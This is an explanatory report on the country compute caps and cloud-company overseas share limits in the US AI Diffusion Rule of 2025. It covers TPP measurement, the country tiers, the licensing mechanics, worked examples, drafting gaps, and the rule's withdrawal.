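# Country compute caps and overseas share limits in US AI chip export policy

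## Background: how US chip controls came to cover most of the world

Country compute caps and overseas share limits were two kinds of quantity limit on US exports of advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, set both in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a regulation usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The caps applied to most of the world's countries. Sellers could ship each of these countries up to 790 million units of computing power under license from 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100, the chip many AI companies used to train their leading models in 2023 and 2024. The share limits applied to large cloud companies from the United States and its close allies, and set the maximum percentages (50%, 25% and 7%) of its own computing power that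 each company could place in various foreign locations.

BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025 and gave exporters until 15 May to comply. On 13 May it announced that it was withdrawing the rule, and on 19 November 2026 it removed most of the rule's text, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

So no company ever had to keep within either limit. Both limits added to a licensing system that BIS already ran, and the rest of this report uses that system's terms.

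### Export licenses and how BIS decides on them

An export license is a government permit for a seller to send a specific quantity of a product to a specific buyer. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the government the power to require one. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditing arm of Congress, summarized the law in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The act authorizes the president to regulate technology exports for national security and foreign policy reasons, and tells the president to do so mainly through the Commerce Department. Commerce keeps a list of controlled items, decides which destinations require a license, and is solely responsible for investigating violations.

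The US can require a license for an export from the United States, a reexport from one foreign country to another, or an in-country transfer between two users in the same foreign country. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS also claims authority over certain chips that never enter the United States, if their makers used US technology, software or tools. Without this rule, a limit on US exports would miss much of the trade, because Nvidia designs its chips in California and has them manufactured in Taiwan.

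A "license exception" is a standing permission to ship controlled items without applying for a license, open to any seller and buyer who meet its conditions. Where no exception fits, the seller applies for a license, and BIS reviews the application under a policy it has published for that type of item and destination. Under a presumption of approval, officials need a reason to refuse, while under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to persuade them to approve. Case-by-case review has no stated presumption either way. A "policy of denial" is stricter than all three.

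These review policies can change even when the license requirement does not. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Sellers of those chips still had to apply for a license, but they had a better chance of getting one.

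### The unit of measurement: total processing performance

To control chips by strength, BIS needed one number that would work across different designs. The definition it uses dates from a rule of October 2023, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) set out "total processing performance", or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can theoretically perform each second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and the computation in AI models consists largely of such steps. The formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The result usually equals the speed on a manufacturer's data sheet, and TPP is that result multiplied by the number of bits in each input.

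Nvidia lists the fastest version of the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The same chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, at about 1,979 trillion operations per second, and multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives about the same TPP. The formula includes bit length so that a chip's TPP doesn't double merely because it is working with numbers half as long. If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips over zeros, but BIS counts only the speed for ordinary, "dense" calculations.

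A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the most tightly controlled category, which the control list calls 3A090.a. BIS's example of a chip at the threshold runs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and the H100 runs more than three times as many. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 can also fall into the category if its performance per square millimeter of silicon is high enough, so a designer can't escape the control just by making the chip smaller.

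A shipment's TPP is the sum of the TPP of its chips. A thousand H100s total 15.8 million TPP, and 50,000 total 790 million. TPP measures peak arithmetic speed but not memory or networking, which also affect how well a large group of chips can train a model. Because TPP measures performance, a country buying newer, faster chips would reach a fixed TPP cap with fewer of them.

### From China to more than 40 countries, 2022 to 2024

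BIS issued its first controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They required a license to send advanced chips or chipmaking equipment to China or to certain organizations on the Entity List, a US government blacklist. BIS argued that China could use the chips to modernize its military, improve the design and testing of weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and run surveillance systems that violate human rights. Nvidia responded by redesigning its AI products so it could keep selling in China.

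In October 2023 BIS revised the technical thresholds and extended the license requirement to countries in three US export-control groups: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo, including China). It left out countries that also belonged to either of two groups of closer partners. The controls then covered more than 40 countries across the Middle East, Africa and Asia, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted in The Spokesman-Review as *US weighs capping exports of AI chips from Nvidia and AMD*. The concern was that chips sold legally to buyers in these countries might be diverted to China through resale or smuggling. Morrison Foerster notes that, after the AI Diffusion Rule, the November 2026 rule restored the license requirement for the three groups and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

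The 2023 rule also extended controls based on ownership, because a Chinese company could get around a rule about destinations by setting up a subsidiary elsewhere and buying chips there. BIS later cited credible press reports of companies doing this. The 2023 rule required a license for sales anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. This requirement also survived, though for a time its status was unclear. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) describes guidance of 31 May 2026 in which BIS confirmed that the requirement still applied to such subsidiaries.

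In the 2023 rule, BIS adopted a presumption of approval for the newly covered countries and kept the presumption of denial for Macau, the arms-embargoed countries and companies based in any of these places. The presumption did not depend on quantity, so an application to send 100 chips to the United Arab Emirates formally started from the same presumption as one to send 100,000. In practice, officials slowed approvals of high-volume orders to the Middle East and elsewhere while they argued about what the policy should be, The Spokesman-Review reported.

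The next step made large orders easier for buyers the US government trusted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), published on 2 October, extended an existing program for pre-approved customers to data centers. An operator would have to pass a single vetting and agree to security conditions, and its national government would have to make security commitments too. Suppliers could then ship to the operator without a new license for each order. The program was open to data centers in countries where importing these chips required a US license, except those under an arms embargo.

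Under pre-approval, the United States assessed whether it could trust each buyer's data center with advanced chips, but the process did not determine how many chips a country's trusted buyers should have in total.

### The Gulf states and the first talk of country caps

That second question came up mainly because of the Persian Gulf. According to the German broadcaster DW, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar are among the world's most eager spenders on AI, which they see as a way to make their economies less dependent on oil. They wanted very large numbers of chips and could pay for them, but since October 2023 they had needed American permission to buy them.

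Washington used that permission as a bargaining tool. The best-known case involved G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company with links to the Chinese technology company Huawei. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that G42 agreed during the Biden administration to divest from Huawei, which cleared the way for a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft that included data centers in the Emirates. Officials who saw chip licenses as leverage considered the deal a success because a major Gulf company had shifted its technology ties from China to the United States. Some Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would ever fully separate from China. If they were right, every additional shipment would add to the risk, and a promise from the buyer would not be enough protection.

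In October 2024, about two weeks after BIS published the data-center program, Bloomberg reported that the Biden administration was discussing a cap on export licenses for particular countries. Unnamed people familiar with the talks called them early and fluid but said the idea had gained ground in recent weeks. Officials were focusing on the Gulf. *Commerce Considering Country-Specific Chip Export Caps* (Friedland, 2024), a newsletter item from a Georgetown University research center, interpreted the two measures as parts of one attempt to continue a lucrative trade while keeping the chips out of the wrong hands.

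US officials also had concerns beyond China, and two members of the White House National Security Council had raised them at a public forum that June. Tarun Chhabra, its senior director for technology, said the United States would have to ask how countries with a strong internal surveillance apparatus meant to use AI. Maher Bitar raised the danger to American intelligence staff working abroad. A government could use AI to watch its own citizens or identify foreign agents without smuggling any chips out of the data center named on the original license. A cap on the quantity of chips addresses these risks only bluntly, because it limits the total computing power available for good and bad uses alike.

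The officials disagreed most sharply about what buyers would do if the United States held back. According to an account carried by The Spokesman-Review, one camp wanted tighter restrictions while America's negotiating position was strong. Chinese chips still trailed the best American ones, and this camp thought a serious rival to Nvidia was a distant possibility. The other camp feared that if American technology became too hard to buy, Huawei or another foreign maker would eventually win those customers, presumably with fewer conditions attached. The United States would then lose both the sales and its influence over how these countries used AI. The merits of a cap therefore depended partly on how Chinese manufacturing would develop, which nobody could forecast with much confidence in 2024.

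Bloomberg also pointed out that caps could be hard to enforce, would strain diplomatic relationships, and might be difficult to finish in President Biden's last few months in office. The administration finished five days before he left office. By then the plan had grown to cover countries well beyond the Gulf.

### Three tiers of countries

BIS called the new rule a "logical extension" of its earlier controls, which were based on a finding that even a small number of advanced chips could be dangerous in the hands of certain foreign militaries and intelligence services. During 2024, BIS worked with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and with the intelligence agencies to study the effect of selling large quantities of chips to everyone else. It concluded that national security required limiting exports that were large enough to train the most advanced AI models.

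Before the AI Diffusion Rule, a buyer needed a license because of where it was or who owned it. The rule required a license to export the top category of chips to any destination, including Canada and Japan, and then made exceptions. How much the requirement affected a buyer depended on which of three groups its country belonged to. Almost everyone who wrote about the rule called these groups "tiers", though its text does not use the word.

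| Group | Countries | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | The United States and 18 allies | No license for companies based in these countries, once the buyer had certified that it would follow certain conditions; presumption of approval for other applications |
| Tier 2 | Most other countries | No license for small orders; presumption of approval for larger ones up to the country's ceiling, then a policy of denial; separate and larger allowances for pre-approved data-center operators |
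| Tier 3 | Arms-embargoed countries, including China, plus Macau | Presumption of denial, as before |

The 18 allies were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS said it chose countries whose governments had measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technologies. Each country also had to have an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI in ways that served the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its partners.

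The first criterion is fairly concrete, since an outsider can look at a country's export control laws and how well it enforces them. The second is much looser, and BIS did not word it consistently. Later in the same document, when explaining the rule's separate controls on AI model weights (the numerical values that a model learns in training), BIS described the ecosystem as one in which firms will put AI to uses with significant economic benefits, and no longer mentioned shared security interests. BIS also did not publish an assessment of each country against the criteria, so a government left off the list could not tell which one it had failed. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the list. Tier 2 included Poland, Portugal and Austria, as well as Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore and the Gulf states whose orders had started the discussion.

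A buyer's treatment depended on its ownership as well as its location, because BIS kept the ownership test from 2023 and widened it. A company could use the Tier 1 exemption only if its headquarters and ultimate parent were both in Tier 1. An Indian company with a data center in Frankfurt could not use it, and a Chinese company there would have faced the same presumption of denial as in Shanghai.

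## The ceiling on each country

Licensed large orders from each Tier 2 country could total no more than 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security called this limit a "country allocation", the law firm Perkins Coie called it a quota, and many others called it a cap.

BIS wrote the ceiling into section 742.6(b)(10) of the export regulations as a policy for reviewing applications. BIS would presume approval until the TPP licensed to a country since the start of 2025 reached the ceiling, and would then apply a policy of denial. Chips imported before 2025 did not count. The ceiling applied to the top category of chips and to the computers and circuit boards that contained them, but not to the weaker chips in the next category.

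BIS set the same ceiling for every Tier 2 country, regardless of population, wealth or existing data centers. India has about 1.4 billion people and Iceland about 400,000, so 50,000 H100s would come to one chip for every 28,000 Indians or one for every eight Icelanders. A uniform ceiling was at least simple to administer, and BIS did not have to explain to one government why its neighbor had received more.

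### A limit on the total, not on each year's imports

BIS described the ceiling as a "permitted cumulative installed base", meaning that it limits the chips a country has at any one time rather than the chips that arrive each year. A country that used all 790 million TPP in 2025 would get no new allowance in January 2026 or January 2027.

Room could open up again only when chips dropped out of the count. In the preamble, the long explanation that precedes the legal text of a US regulation, BIS wrote that chips would stop counting after loss, damage, failure, relocation or resale. The room left in a country at any moment would therefore be:

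room left = 790 million − TPP licensed since the start of 2025 + TPP of those chips since lost, broken, moved or resold

For example, if a country had reached its ceiling and an operator there scrapped 1,000 worn-out H100s, the country would regain 15.8 million TPP. Any buyer in the country could then apply to use that capacity.

It is less clear how BIS would have made these subtractions. For the country ceilings, the sentence about lost and broken chips appears only in the preamble. The legal text has a matching sentence for pre-approved national operators, but for countries it only requires BIS to add up what it has licensed, and that sum can never fall. BIS would also have needed reports of the losses. The rule required these twice a year from pre-approved operators but not from buyers under ordinary licenses, though BIS could perhaps have made them a condition of each license.

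Two items on the list of losses, resale and "loss" itself, would have caused trouble in practice. A chip resold within the country would still have been there, but the new owner would have needed its own authorization, so presumably BIS would have removed the chip from the count and then added it back. "Loss", read literally, includes theft. If smugglers had stolen 1,000 chips from a warehouse and sent them to China, the country they came from could have imported 1,000 more, though BIS could still have refused the same buyer's next application.

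The preamble also contains a sentence that contradicts the three-year total. BIS wrote that it would measure a country's progress by adding up the TPP licensed to it "in a given calendar year". Taken alone, this would mean the count reset every January. A country could then have received 790 million TPP in each of the three years, or about 150,000 H100s in total by the end of 2027.

The three-year reading is much stronger. In the corresponding passage of the legal text, which is what binds exporters and officials, BIS wrote that it would count "cumulatively beginning in 2025". Elsewhere in the preamble, BIS also described the 790 million as covering the entire period through 2027. *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), a guide by the law firm Hughes Hubbard for companies in Tier 2 countries, gives the same interpretation. The calendar-year sentence may be a drafting error, though an exporter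 planning three years of shipments would have wanted BIS to correct it.

BIS also gave inconsistent starting dates for the count. The preamble used 13 January 2025, the day the rule took effect, while the BIS website used 1 January. That twelve-day difference hardly matters, but the delay before exporters had to comply could have mattered more. Until 15 May, they could keep shipping to countries such as Poland without a license, because the 2023 controls did not cover them. BIS wrote that it would count exports from January, but it planned to count them using license applications, which these shipments did not have. A Polish company that moved quickly could have filled a data center before the ceiling applied, and the rule leaves unclear whether those chips would have counted toward Poland's ceiling.

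### How an application would have worked

Suppose that a data center operator in Kenya, without pre-approval, wanted 10,000 H100s.

The seller would first need a contract, because BIS required a purchase order, or an equally firm agreement, with every application for these chips. The buyer could make the order conditional on BIS granting the license, but the order had to be for actual goods, and BIS would generally license no more than the quantity ordered. This made it harder for a seller to reserve part of Kenya's ceiling for customers it had not yet found.

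Next, the seller would add up the TPP of all the chips and enter the total in BIS's online application form. Ten thousand H100s at 15,800 TPP each come to 158 million TPP. A seller supplying several countries had to file a separate application for each, because BIS kept its tally by destination. In an example from Hughes Hubbard, a company based in Mumbai wants to run data centers in Kenya and Israel. Without pre-approval, its orders would have counted against the Kenyan and Israeli ceilings, not India's.

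BIS would then check whether enough of Kenya's ceiling remained for the order, which would take up a fifth of it. If BIS had already licensed 632 million TPP or less to Kenya, the order would fit, and officials would start from a presumption of approval. They could still refuse it, for example if they suspected that the buyer would pass the chips on.

Once the ceiling was full, the policy of denial applied. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), another law firm's guide, instead lists a "presumption of denial" for orders above the ceiling. BIS used that phrase in a general passage of the preamble about large quantities of chips, but its legal text on the ceiling sets the stricter policy of denial, which leaves an applicant much less room to argue for an exception. BIS did not explain how it would treat an order that only partly fit. If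 Kenya had room for 6,000 more H100s and the operator asked for 10,000, officials might have licensed 6,000 or refused the whole order.

BIS set no order of priority among buyers, reserved no share for universities, hospitals or small companies, and gave the Kenyan government no role in dividing the country's allowance. One big company could have taken all of it. Hughes Hubbard warned clients that the rule had started a race for each country's quota, and that startups and other late arrivals might find nothing left. Once a quota ran out, only pre-approved operators could have received large shipments.

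An approved license would usually last one year, compared with four years for most other goods. The seller had to ship within that time or ask BIS for more, either in the application or later. A short license makes sense under a ceiling, since an unused approval takes up capacity that another buyer could have had. But BIS did not say whether unshipped chips would stop counting against the ceiling when their license expired. It counted the chips it had licensed, and its list of losses covered only chips that had broken, gone missing, moved or changed owners. If the ceiling was meant to limit installed chips, chips that never arrived should not have counted against it.

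### The public dashboard

Buyers needed to know how much of a country's allocation was left before they signed contracts, and BIS promised "timely updates" on its website. The page, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, had a "Country Allocation Dashboard" with a downloadable table that was to list each country's allocation and the TPP that BIS had licensed to it so far. BIS planned to publish only totals, so the table would not have shown which companies had received the licenses.

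The only known version of the dashboard is dated 15 January 2025, the day BIS published the rule. By then the count had been running for two weeks at most, and exporters did not have to comply for another four months. The dashboard therefore does not show how quickly any country would have used up its ceiling. BIS announced the rule's withdrawal before the system was due to start.

Even with regular updates, the dashboard would have been an imperfect guide, because it was designed to show licenses BIS had granted, not applications still under review. A buyer could have seen room for 10,000 chips, signed a contract, and then lost that room to a competitor whose application was already pending.

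### Small orders without a license

A buyer who wanted fewer chips could avoid this procedure by using License Exception LPP (Low Processing Performance), which let one buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year without a license. That is about 1,700 H100s, or 3.4% of a country's ceiling. BIS considered this far too little to train the most advanced AI models.

This allowance did reset every January. A buyer who used all of it in 2025, 2026 and 2027 could have collected about 5,100 H100s. None of them would have counted toward the country's ceiling, because BIS counted only licensed chips.

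Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) sets out the conditions:

- The limit applied to the ultimate parent company that owned the chips. A corporate group therefore had one allowance, no matter how many subsidiaries placed orders.
- The seller had to export directly to the buyer. In the preamble, BIS ruled out sales through distributors, so a local dealer could not import a large batch and sell it in small lots.
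- Before the first shipment, the buyer had to certify that it had not already received 26.9 million TPP under the exemption that year, and that it would not pass the chips to prohibited users. The seller had to email this certificate to BIS within 30 days of the export.
- The seller had to notify BIS in advance of any shipment of more than 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.
- The buyer had to tell BIS when it reached the annual limit.

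The system relied heavily on the buyer's honesty. A buyer could order from several sellers, none of whom could see what the others had shipped. BIS would receive all the certificates, but its template required a general description of the goods, not the number of chips. Shipments below 3.2 million TPP needed no advance notice.

The certificate's wording left another gap. According to the preamble, the buyer would confirm that the new order would not take it over the limit, but the legal text required the buyer to state only that it had not yet reached the limit. A company that had already received 20 million TPP could truthfully sign the certificate and order another 20 million. It would still have broken the rule, but the seller could not have known this from the certificate.

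Companies from Tier 1 had more flexibility. If a Tier 1 company owned chips that another company would operate, it could count the shipment against the operator's allowance. An American company working with three separate operators could therefore have supplied each with up to 26.9 million TPP a year, provided the operators had not used their allowances on other purchases.

A more basic problem was that the exemption might not have applied to all the buyers BIS intended it for, who were those everywhere outside Tier 3. Section 740.2 of the regulations lists the only license exceptions that sellers may use when they ship these chips to the countries covered since 2023, and BIS left the new exemption off that list when it revised the section. Read literally, this would have denied the exemption to small buyers in the Tier 2 countries that the 2023 controls covered, including the Gulf states.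 It was probably an oversight, since BIS described the exemption in the preamble as part of its approach to all of Tier 2. A cautious exporter would still have wanted written confirmation before shipping to Abu Dhabi without a license.

### Raising the ceiling through government assurances

The ceiling could as much as double if a country's government assured the United States that it would protect the chips in line with US national security interests. Doubling it would have brought the total for 2025 to 2027 to 1.58 billion TPP, or about 100,000 H100s.

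The State and Commerce Departments would lead the talks. Companies could also prompt them. An applicant that wanted to exceed the ceiling was supposed to say so in its license application and give contact details for the foreign officials BIS should approach. Once the US government was satisfied with the assurances, BIS would add the country to a published list.

BIS wrote that allocations "may be increased up to 100%", which left it free to give a government that had provided its assurances an increase of only 20%, or none. BIS did not publish a model agreement or explain what a government would have to promise, such as inspections of data centers or new laws against reexporting chips. It had also been vague about how a country could qualify for Tier 1, but in this case a government could at least negotiate.

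No country appears to have obtained an increase. When BIS published its list of countries with higher ceilings in January 2025, the list was empty. It was still empty on 28 July 2025, when CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US trade regulations, last checked the text of its *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025). By then governments had little reason to ask for an increase, because a higher ceiling would not help a country if BIS was not going to enforce the ordinary one.

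### What would have happened after 2027

BIS set no ceiling for 2028 or later because, it said, national security needs, world politics and the AI industry were changing. It planned to review the numbers every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense.

This left buyers unsure what would happen on 1 January 2028 if BIS did nothing. The 790 million TPP limit covered "the period from 2025 to 2027", so one could argue that it would expire after 2027. But BIS wrote in the preamble that its licensing policies would continue to apply unless it changed the regulations. On that reading, a country that had reached its ceiling would have stayed there until BIS published a new number.

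How BIS counted chips toward the new ceiling would have mattered more than the ceiling's size. If BIS had kept counting all the chips licensed since 2025, a ceiling of 1 billion TPP for 2028 would have given a country that had already reached its old ceiling only 210 million TPP of new room. If BIS had started a new count, the same ceiling would have allowed that country the whole 1 billion. A company planning a data center that would open in 2028 could not have known which method BIS would use.

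The ceiling stayed in the published regulations long after BIS had abandoned it. Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes the period after May 2025 as one of non-enforcement, while the text of the rule remained in the regulations. On 26 August 2026, the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile still contained instructions for applicants to attach a purchase order and calculate the TPP for each country that had a limit.

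The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formalized the rescission in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), about 13 months before the three-year period would have ended. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS removed several of the rule's license exceptions at the same time but kept the one for companies that make and store chips.

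## The limits on where cloud firms could put their chips

The country ceiling applied to orders that needed an individual license. A large cloud company from the United States or one of the 18 allies could avoid those licenses by becoming a Universal Validated End User (UVEU), a customer that BIS had vetted once for data centers in most of the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed on its website that chips sent to a UVEU would not count against any country's ceiling. The company had to keep within these limits instead:

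- It could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside Tier 1.
- It could place no more than 7% in any single country outside Tier 1.
- If it had its headquarters in the United States, it could place no more than 50% outside the United States.

### How a company became a UVEU

The company that owned the chips had to apply for UVEU status, and it needed a headquarters or an ultimate parent in Tier 1. If a different company ran the chips, that company needed UVEU status too. Oracle's *America Last* (2025), a blog post attacking the rule, named Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle itself as companies that would have to apply.

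An applicant had to accept a long list of conditions. For example, the server areas in its data centers could have no windows, and each data center needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. An outside assessor had to certify its cybersecurity every year. The company also had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips made by Chinese companies.

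BIS planned to decide on complete applications within 30 days "as appropriate", a qualifier that gave it some flexibility. It also promised not to add requirements to the published list when it granted the original application. Once approved, a UVEU could build in Brazil, Poland or Malaysia without case-by-case licensing, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025).

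UVEU status was voluntary, and the limits applied only to companies that had it. An American company that never applied could still have used the Tier 1 exemption, which had no quantity limit, to put 80% of its chips in allied countries such as Norway and Japan. To build in Tier 2, however, it would have needed ordinary licenses, the small-order exemption, or a national authorization (NVEU) with fixed limits of its own. Companies therefore had to meet the 50% limit only if they wanted the easier access to Tier 2 that UVEU status gave.

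### Where each limit applied

The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the three limits in paragraph 6 of Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the export regulations. They worked differently for American and allied companies:

| Location of chips | UVEU with headquarters in the United States | UVEU with headquarters in an allied country |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50% | No minimum |
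| Any one allied country | Up to 50% | Up to 100% |
| All Tier 2 countries together | Up to 25% | Up to 25% |
| Any one Tier 2 country | Up to 7% | Up to 7% |
| Tier 3 | None | None |

BIS required only UVEUs that were "U.S.-headquartered entities" to keep half of their computing power in the United States, so a Japanese cloud company could have kept all its chips in Japan. Some early summaries, including the Carnegie Endowment's, described the requirement as if it applied to every UVEU.

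BIS set no single-country limit inside Tier 1, so an American company could have put all the chips it was allowed to keep abroad, up to half its total, in Ireland. Chips in Tier 2 also counted toward that half, so a company that placed the full 25% in Tier 2 had at most 25% left for Tier 1 allies.

Paragraph 6 left a gap because it applied the limits only to UVEUs "headquartered" in Tier 1. A company could qualify as a UVEU through its ultimate parent, so a Singapore-based subsidiary of an American company could have applied in its own name. Read literally, none of the three limits would have covered that subsidiary. BIS almost certainly did not intend this, since it wrote in the preamble that all UVEUs would face geographic limits. BIS could also have withdrawn the authorization of a company that relied on the literal reading.

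### What counted as a company's computing power

Each limit was a percentage of a total, so its effect depended on how BIS defined the total. For any location, the calculation was:

share in a location = TPP of the group's controlled chips there ÷ TPP of all the group's controlled chips worldwide

The "group" was the company and all its parents and subsidiaries, so a cloud company could not lower its share in India by having an Indian subsidiary own the chips there. The definition also helped a company with a large parent, because the parent's chips at home increased the total used to calculate the share. BIS counted chips that the group owned, which made leased chips and joint ventures harder to count.

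Only chips in the most tightly controlled category counted in the numerator and denominator of a firm's share, regardless of who designed them. A cloud company's own AI chip counted in the same way as one from Nvidia if it was fast enough to fall into that category.

BIS excluded chips imported before 2025 from the country ceilings. Paragraph 6 had no such exclusion, so the H100s that a company had installed in 2023 and 2024 would have counted. This helped companies that had already built large data centers in the United States and hurt any that had started out mainly in Tier 2.

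BIS limited what a UVEU could "transfer or install", so uninstalled chips at a foreign site also counted against its allowance. The company's total depended only on which chips it owned. Read literally, the rule would have let a company raise its total by buying chips and storing them in an American warehouse until it had the electricity to run them.

The total would also have changed whenever a company replaced or scrapped chips. If a company with a million H100s swapped 200,000 of those in the United States for the same number of chips with twice the TPP, its total would have risen to 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and its limit in any one Tier 2 country would have risen from 70,000 to 84,000.

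Scrapping chips elsewhere raises a company's share in Tier 2. If the company has 250,000 H100s in Tier 2 and scraps 100,000 old ones in Ohio, its Tier 2 share rises from 25% to almost 28%, even if it exports nothing. BIS did not explain how it would treat this. The rule banned transferring or installing too many chips, so scrapping alone may not have broken it, but the company probably could not have sent more chips to Tier 2 until its share came back down.

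### A worked example: one million H100s

Suppose an American UVEU owns chips equal to 1,000,000 H100s, or 15.8 billion TPP. It must keep at least 500,000 in the United States. Of the other 500,000, up to 250,000 can go to Tier 2 countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them.

To use its full Tier 2 allowance, the company has to build in at least four countries. Three countries filled to the maximum hold 210,000 chips, which leaves 40,000 for a fourth. A company that wanted to serve all of Southeast Asia from Malaysia, for example, could have used little more than a quarter of its allowance there.

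Now suppose that the company wants a single site with 100,000 H100s in one Tier 2 country. This is the total it needs:

100,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 1,430,000 H100-equivalents

The chips at the new site also count toward the company's total. If the company has no chips in that country yet, it must add about 430,000 overall, with 100,000 at the site and roughly 330,000 elsewhere. At least 715,000 chips in the enlarged fleet must be in the United States, so if the company started with the minimum of 500,000 there, it must put about 215,000 of the new chips in American data centers.

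The limits can also be written as ratios. A UVEU needed about 13 chips elsewhere for every chip in a given Tier 2 country, and three chips in Tier 1 for every chip anywhere in Tier 2. An American UVEU also needed one chip at home for every chip abroad.

Because of these ratios, a company that fell behind on construction in the United States would have had to slow down in Tier 2 countries as well, or buy the chips for its American sites early and store them.

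### Reports, notices and penalties

BIS kept the tally for the country ceilings, but each company kept its own for the share limits, and BIS checked it afterwards. The Census Bureau runs the system in which American exporters record their shipments. Its notice *New BIS License Types* introduced a code, C76, for shipments to UVEUs and made the UVEU responsible for staying within the geographic limits. A seller could enter the code without knowing how much of the buyer's allowance was left.

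BIS's main tool was a report due every 1 February and 1 August. In it, a UVEU had to state how many chips its whole corporate group had bought, moved between countries, installed, lost, scrapped or resold, facility by facility. It also had to break down its total computing power by location. Because the limits were shares, BIS also needed information that export controls don't normally require, about chips in the United States that had never crossed a border.

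The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a second set of reports from each UVEU on 15 January and 15 July, listing the chips the UVEU had received under its authorization and the dates they arrived. A UVEU would have filed two overlapping reports within 17 days, twice a year, and BIS gave no reason for the duplication. Companies that shipped chips to a UVEU from one foreign country to another also had to report the chips' quantities, values and destinations, so BIS could have compared the sellers' figures with the buyer's.

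For the February and August report, BIS asked for a list of the chips installed at each facility but, through a string of exceptions, seems to have excluded facilities in Tier 2, the only places where the 25% and 7% limits applied. This was probably a drafting mistake, because BIS began the same paragraph by requiring a "complete" account, and the breakdown of total computing power clearly included Tier 2.

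A more important question is when a company had to be within the limits. For the 50% limit only, BIS specified that it would measure the share "on the reporting dates". On that wording, an American UVEU could have had 55% of its computing power abroad in April if it was back to 50% by 1 August. BIS may have meant the reporting dates to cover the 25% and 7% limits too, since it had no other regular count of a company's whole fleet. Or it may have meant those two limits to apply continuously, a stricter rule that a careful company would have assumed, under which every shipment to Tier 2 had to fit within the limits on the day it arrived.

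A UVEU also had to notify BIS 180 days before receiving any chips at a new data center, and 60 days before using its authorization to move chips from one country to another or building in a country it had not told BIS about. BIS could respond by requiring a license for the move or by setting extra conditions for entering the country. A company well under the 7% limit could therefore still have been refused permission to move chips or enter a country, and it could have waited half a year for the first chips at a planned site.

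UVEUs had to report any breach of the conditions to BIS, keep their records for five years, and allow BIS to audit their facilities. For violations, BIS could revoke the authorization in one country or worldwide, refuse further chips or licenses, and impose the usual penalties under US law.

Losing UVEU status could have severely limited a company's ability to expand. For example, the company with 70,000 H100s in one Tier 2 country would have had to compete with local buyers to add more there, under a ceiling of 50,000 that others might already have filled. BIS did not explain what would happen to the chips already installed.

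BIS also published no scale of penalties, so a company could not tell whether a share of 7.2% would bring a warning or the loss of its status. BIS might have hesitated to revoke that status over a small excess, especially when thousands of the company's customers depended on the data center.

The limits on cloud firms would have relied on honest reporting, as the small-order exemption did, but BIS would have had far fewer companies to watch, and those companies had much more to lose. Guests on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast about the rule, discussed BIS's limited enforcement capacity and how much it needed to know where chips were. Regular inventories from a handful of large companies would have helped BIS track chips without requiring many more inspectors.

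BIS never took the first measurement, because it had dropped the rule before the first reporting date after the compliance deadline, 1 August 2025.

### How a share differs from a fixed ceiling

Linklaters' *From Chips to AI Models*, a law firm's guide, described a UVEU as free to deploy an unlimited number of chips, subject to geographic quotas. Each Tier 2 country's ceiling, by contrast, was a fixed amount through 2027. The difference becomes clear when the same percentages apply to American companies of different sizes:

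| Company's total, in H100-equivalents | Minimum in the United States | Maximum in all of Tier 2 | Maximum in one Tier 2 country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,400 |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 7,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 | 70,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1,500,000 | 750,000 | 210,000 |

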